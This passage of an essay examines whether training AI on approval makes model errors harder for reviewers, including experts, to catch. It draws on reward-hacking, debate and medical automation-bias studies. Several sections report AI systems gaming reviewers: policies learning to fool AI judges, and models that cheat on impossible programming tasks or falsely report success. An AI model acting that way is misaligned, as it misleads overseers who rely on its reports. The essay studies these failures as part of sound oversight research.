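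Independent checking made a large difference. The researchers also trained the policy with a reward from Qwen3-4B, which first solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution. Qwen3-4B then accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers, both before and after training. The policy didn't become reliably more accurate, but it didn't learn to fool the verifier either.

Having the judge reason before scoring answers may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, while those trained against reasoning judges improved when scored by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. But that model is also an AI judge, so the rising scores could reflect better answers, more persuasive ones or both.

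### From AI judges to people

The general mechanism should also apply to human graders, because it requires only a grader with consistent weaknesses and a policy that can discover them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when the DeepMind researchers trained a policy on a fifth of their problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did. They suggest that the judge made similar mistakes on every problem, whereas each problem needed different mathematics. If a reward model has learned its raters' shared weaknesses, a policy could exploit them across problems in the same way.

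The specific tricks are less likely to work on human evaluators. Few people would accept a solution because it contained an imaginary judge's approval. The judge and policy also came from the same family of models, so they may have had blind spots in common that a person wouldn't have. But skipped steps and false claims about a long text could fool anyone who doesn't check them.

Unlike a frozen judge, people can also notice a repeated trick, warn one another and change how they work, although they get tired. They are also slower than the AI judge, which could attempt a whole competition problem for every solution it graded. No rater could do that in a few minutes. A hurried rater may be more like the weakened judge, which had no time to reason and was the one that accepted the critic's invented quotations as real.

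Mathematics is also unusually favourable because a critic can point to a definite mistake. The DeepMind researchers warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect where correctness is partly a matter of judgment. Even in mathematics, a critic they trained on the true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too unresponsive to arguments.

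In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers expect AI judges to become a more important source of training rewards, partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results, but the answers they audited would already have been selected for convincing an AI judge.

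## What the results show about expert reviewers

Most of the judges in these experiments were students, freelancers or members of the public, and many had only minutes to decide. Decisions about powerful AI systems are supposed to rely on specialists. For example, a developer might write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, and ask experts to look for flaws in it. AI models now do some of the research behind such arguments. Training on approval can make a model's mistakes more convincing to a student with ten minutes, but the same may not be true for a specialist with two weeks.

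### How an expert review differs from the experiments

Specialists should be harder to mislead because they notice claims that conflict with what they know and have a better idea of what evidence should exist. But a safety case for a new model deals with unsettled questions and draws on several fields, so a reviewer may be an expert on one chapter but not the next. Relying on AI may also erode expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in medical diagnosis, including a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detector and 22.4% in the three months afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

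More time should also help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that people defer to automated advice more under time pressure, though highly experienced practitioners also defer to it. But the time available for each claim matters more than the total. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, points out that AI agents can produce research much faster than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

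Access to sources is probably the experts' biggest advantage over judges who could not see the story. Most of the consultancies that misled Khan and colleagues' judges involved evidence that the judge never got from the consultant. A reviewer with the raw data can look for such evidence directly, but an outside reviewer who sees only what the developer chooses to provide is closer to the position of those judges.

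Experts can also rerun an experiment or design a new one, but this helps only if their tests differ from the ones the work has already been selected to pass. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run tests too, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them. For a safety case, the most informative test would be to put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, which nobody can do safely. Researchers have to test something related instead, such as the model's honesty in a simulation, and then judge how far the result applies to real use.

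When one team writes a safety case and another reads it, no one argues the other side. This is much like consultancy, where judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than in debates. Having a separate team or model argue against the case should make reviewers harder to mislead, provided that the opponent can recognise the errors.

A stronger model mostly makes the expert's job harder. Wen and colleagues' models were very weak by current standards. A stronger one makes fewer mistakes but can produce better arguments for them, and it may draw on more knowledge than its reviewer has. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. Perhaps checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning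 as making one, so they couldn't easily tell when to trust the model.

Finally, experts become reliable partly by finding out when they were wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges practised on questions whose answers they later learned, but the reviewers of a safety case may never learn whether they were right. Even regular use can leave a failure hidden. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see its overall error rate.

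### Doctors given wrong advice

The most direct evidence on experts comes from medicine. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on the standard scale for breast scans. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

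| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience reduced the difference by about two-fifths but didn't remove it. The radiologists also had the scan in front of them, so they weren't deferring for lack of evidence. The wrong suggestions came without any argument, and nobody had optimised them to be convincing, but the radiologists' trust in the system was enough to mislead many of them.

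These figures probably overstate the harm in ordinary practice. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, making them much less reliable than the systems clinics use, and no patient depended on the readings. The differences also include any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, so they don't measure how much incorrect ones lowered accuracy below what the radiologists could have achieved alone.

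Other research fills part of that gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below its unaided level. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. So a system can mislead experts by omission, as the consultants did when they left out inconvenient passages.

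Doctors also follow wrong automated advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart recordings that software had wrongly labelled as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary drugs in 10%.

People defer in this way to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

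### Physicians trained to be sceptical of AI

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, more closely resembles reviewing a model's written argument. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The advice was sound for half the physicians. For the others, the researchers had inserted serious errors on three of the six cases.

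Physicians given flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 14 points lower with flawed advice. If the score is an average over all six cases, the difference was probably larger on the three where the advice was flawed.

Both groups had access to the model, so some of the 14 points may come from sound advice helping the first group. The trial can't show whether the course was useful, because every physician had taken it. But it shows that trained physicians who were free to ignore the model still reasoned worse when its advice contained errors.

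### Whether an explanation helps

A specialist reviewing a technical case sees reasons as well as conclusions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those reasons help. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and no time limit. One group worked without AI. Another saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and a fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

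Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points better than those without AI and 7.2 points better than those who saw only the diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. The rate was 25% to 31% for the diagnosis alone, depending on whether the model's brief comments were right, and 63% to 80% for the first item on the ranked list.

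Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the ranked list fits that conclusion, but radiologists who saw only the diagnosis resisted wrong advice about equally well. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning brought no significant benefit.

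The 30% comes from only four cases, because GPT-4 was right on the other 16. Some radiologists would presumably have made the same mistakes unaided, so the figure doesn't measure persuasion alone. Still, it suggests that a plausible explanation doesn't necessarily make experts more gullible. Parrish and colleagues' judges, by contrast, did no better with arguments than with quotations alone. The radiologists may have fared better because they could compare each step with a scan they knew how to read.

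This is the most relevant of the medical studies because GPT-4 had been through RLHF and made these mistakes without instructions to deceive anyone. But the radiologists saw no diagnoses from a version of the model without RLHF.

### Errors that specialists overlook

In *EduPanel* (July 2026), Dong, Lin and Lee measured how often people notice planted errors in an AI system's judgments. Twelve raters scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had told the raters to verify the AI's output instead of copying it, but had not mentioned the planted errors.

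The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, where catching one meant giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. A neutral 3 counted as a miss, so the raters didn't accept all of the other 56%. They raised a false alarm on 10% of the scores that were about right. Larger errors were easier to catch, and the raters caught 29% of two-point changes and 55% of four-point changes.

These conditions favoured the raters in some ways. They had already scored every video themselves, and Dong and colleagues kept only errors that a rater could verify from the video. However, "expert" here means someone with a university degree and some teaching experience. One video on cell division put DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI caught this error, but none of the 12 raters did in their own scoring, and one rater commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The results therefore apply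 more to educated people checking an assistant than to specialists checking work in their own field.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers at a NASA research centre, with 10 to 45 years of experience, wrote questions about their own papers and then judged a language model's answers. Without prompting, all ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed that it had invented details of citations, and only because their own name was wrong. When the researchers gave them a checklist of possible errors, several more found invented details (five according to the text, eight according to a table).

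These experts usually caught errors in the substance of their own work but often missed errors in details they didn't think to check. The exact numbers mean little, because the model, Mixtral, was old and weak, and the scientists had a second look as well as a checklist. But the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, who were much less expert, had a similar weakness.

None of these studies tests whether RLHF caused the errors or made them harder to catch. In most of them, the researchers wrote or altered the bad advice. In the others, the mistakes came from a finished system, and the researchers didn't compare its output before and after RLHF. The studies measure how vulnerable experts are to mistakes in general.

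### Judging research proposals

When experts judge research, there may be no known answer to compare their verdicts with. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced this problem in *TASTE* when they built a test of whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Each researcher scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised the scores. The researchers had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour for discussion.

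The published estimate of human accuracy on this test, 77%, is how often other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that one researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the estimate doesn't show whether the preferred proposals were better.

The 77% also applies only to the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs across all confidence levels, barely above chance. In the final set, agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

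Agreement can be turned into a rough estimate of accuracy with some strong assumptions. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each choose it with probability *p*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} \;=\; p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

An agreement rate of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and 53% implies about 62%. But researchers in the same field share training and fashions. If they also share mistakes, they can agree often and still be wrong. A reward model also learns shared mistakes from their ratings more easily than individual quirks, which tend to average out.

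A finished argument gives a reviewer more to check than a choice between proposals does. *TASTE* is therefore better evidence about the parts of a safety case that depend on judgment, such as whether an experiment is relevant to the risk in question. On such matters, one expert's approval may be weak evidence of what another would decide after the same few minutes.

### Proofs that look right

Experts save time by using cues. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how mathematicians form an impression of a proof before they check its steps. A bad proof written by a person usually has a "smell", meaning superficial faults that experienced readers notice before they find the logical error. A good one tends to explain why the result holds and which part was difficult. Because papers in some fields regularly exceed a hundred pages, referees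 often rely on this impression and check every line only for the most important results.

The smell test works on human proofs because people who can write a convincing proof usually understand the math well enough to get it mostly right. Language models learn to produce text that resembles correct proofs, and they can do this very well even when the reasoning is flawed. Klowden and Tao mention AI proofs that looked flawless but relied on an absurd claim, such as that all odd numbers are prime. Stronger models make fewer such blunders, but the smell test is still unreliable for their proofs. If correct and incorrect proofs read equally well, the reader has to check the steps.

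This essay is based on experience and contains no measurement of how often experts are fooled. It fits Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, in which training removed the usual signs of bad code from wrong programs but left the errors.

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Experts then have less to check, but they must still confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Fermat's last theorem concerns whole numbers starting from 1. If the formal version accidentally allows zero, a computer will accept a valid proof that this version is false. Checking for this kind of mistake is much harder in a safety case. A reviewer can confirm that a model passed an honesty test, but no program can certify that the test measures what the developer needs to know.

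### The argument that training leaves the errors reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues apply these concerns to a specific plan, in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. The plan's main product is an estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. They assume the agents are not trying to sabotage the research, and argue that it could still produce a convincing and badly wrong estimate.

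Their argument starts with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Inferring a future model's behaviour from a laboratory result is one example. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, but the training does not discourage mistakes that reviewers miss. The errors in the finished work will therefore mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

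They also give other reasons to expect trouble. An agent may make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, it might choose a file name that tips off the model under test. Later arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. Reviewers could also approve each study correctly but still draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together.

Suppose ten studies each find that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Agents with the same training may well share assumptions, and a reviewer who reads one study at a time could easily miss this.

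Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it. They cite results on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These examples show that models present failed work as finished. But because researchers caught every case, the examples can't show how many errors go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and expect this to change as the tasks become harder to check.

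The central step is still sound as an argument about selection, because the formula for the trained policy applies to experts' approval as much as to students'. But the formula alone isn't enough to predict how convincing the remaining errors will become, or how many there will be.

### When better checking makes honesty pay

The case for optimism is that good reviewers change what a model gains by misleading them. Suppose a model has failed at a task and can either admit it or present the failure as a success. Let *h* be the average reward for admitting failure and *f* the chance that the reviewer accepts the false report. Under the same formula, training multiplies the odds of a false report against an honest one by

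$$\exp\!\left(\frac{f-h}{\beta}\right).$$

With β = 0.1 and *h* = 0.4, a reviewer who accepts 60% of false reports multiplies those odds by about 7.4, and one who accepts 20% divides them by the same amount. The reviewer only has to catch enough false reports that honesty earns more reward on average. Rewarding honest admissions more also helps and is easier than improving the checking. If reviewers give no credit for admitted failure, bluffing earns more on average than honesty, however rarely it succeeds.

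Some earlier experiments support this view. In Wen and colleagues' study, the false positive rate rose much less when they rewarded programs for passing all the tests. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the policy did not learn to fool a verifier that solved each problem itself. An expert with time, sources and tests is more like that verifier than a hurried rater.

However, a model can only learn to give right answers if it sometimes produces them. In another invented example, the same careful reviewer checks reports on two tasks. The reviewer approves 90% of right reports, 5% of reports with obvious errors and 60% of reports with hidden errors, and β is 0.25. Before training, half of the model's reports are right on the easier task, but only 2% are right on the harder one.

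| Measure | Easier task: before → after | Harder task: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right reports | 50.0% → 94.3% | 2.0% → 25.2% |
| Reports with obvious errors | 45.0% → 2.8% | 88.0% → 36.9% |
| Reports with hidden errors | 5.0% → 2.8% | 10.0% → 37.9% |
| False positive rate | 10.5% → 32.5% | 10.6% → 32.8% |
| Share of approved reports that are wrong | 10.4% → 2.1% | 85.2% → 52.1% |

The false positive rate triples on both tasks. On the easier one this hardly matters, because almost all the reports are now right and even hidden errors have become rarer. On the harder one, hidden errors become nearly four times as common, and just over half of the approved reports are wrong. The developer would see approval rise from about 12% to 47% and might reasonably think that the model had learned to do the work. (It has improved, but much less than the approvals suggest.)

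The optimistic case is therefore strongest for work that a model can often get right and an expert can check thoroughly. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with work that is hard to do and hard to check. They also doubt that better-trained judges, clearer interfaces and structured discussion would be enough, because human judgment is itself limited.

Expert reviewers also have an advantage when less careful raters or an AI judge provide the reward. Training then selects for errors that those evaluators miss, but the experts see the work only afterwards and have different blind spots. Earlier experiments suggest that this protection is partial, since some tricks worked mainly on the judge that a model had trained with and others also worked on a different judge. OpenAI's expert testers had vague doubts about the GPT-4o update that did not show up in users' ratings, so an outside check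 can work even when the experts can't say exactly what is wrong.

Experts lose some of that advantage if developers use their objections to revise the work. Suppose a developer keeps revising a flawed safety case until the reviewers approve it, and each version has an independent 10% chance of approval. After ten versions, there is a 65% chance that one has been approved. This process selects for arguments that convince the reviewers, even if no model is trained on their ratings.

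### Measured effects and the missing experiment

Wrong advice makes specialists less accurate, and experience reduces this effect without removing it. People told to verify an AI's output still miss many planted errors, and scientists reading about their own papers overlook details they don't think to check. Safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are worth pursuing. Most of these results come from simulations with an unusual number of errors, so they show that experts can be misled but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

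The claim that training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for specialists to catch is still an inference. It is plausible, because the selection argument applies to any fallible reviewer and experts clearly have consistent weaknesses. But the 18-point rise in false positives among Wen and colleagues' programmers can't be used to estimate the effect on senior engineers who have a week to review each program. These studies also haven't shown that time, sources and tests would make the effect negligible.

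Testing this would require the same specialists to judge wrong answers from one model before and after training on approval. They would need realistic working conditions, including days to work, the source data and the ability to run their own tests. They shouldn't know which version wrote each answer. One copy of the model could train on ratings from hurried lay people, another on ratings from experts and a third on the true answers. The experts who judge the results should be different from those who supplied ratings. Researchers would also have to report both correctness and the false positive rate.

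The tasks need to have known answers but still be difficult for experts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ends, so the model can't recall the solution. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them. This would be easier to run and would show what experts can catch, but it wouldn't show what ordinary training produces, because the errors would be deliberate.

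The amount of expert time required is a serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 30%, at the usual threshold for significance, researchers would need about 290 independent verdicts on wrong answers from each version of the model. At one day per verdict, a single before-and-after comparison would take 580 days of expert work. Detecting a rise as large as the 24 points in the original reading experiment would take only about 110 days. Researchers could reasonably start by showing experts the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' experiment, or wrong answers from the repaired reading pipeline, and varying how long they have to check them.
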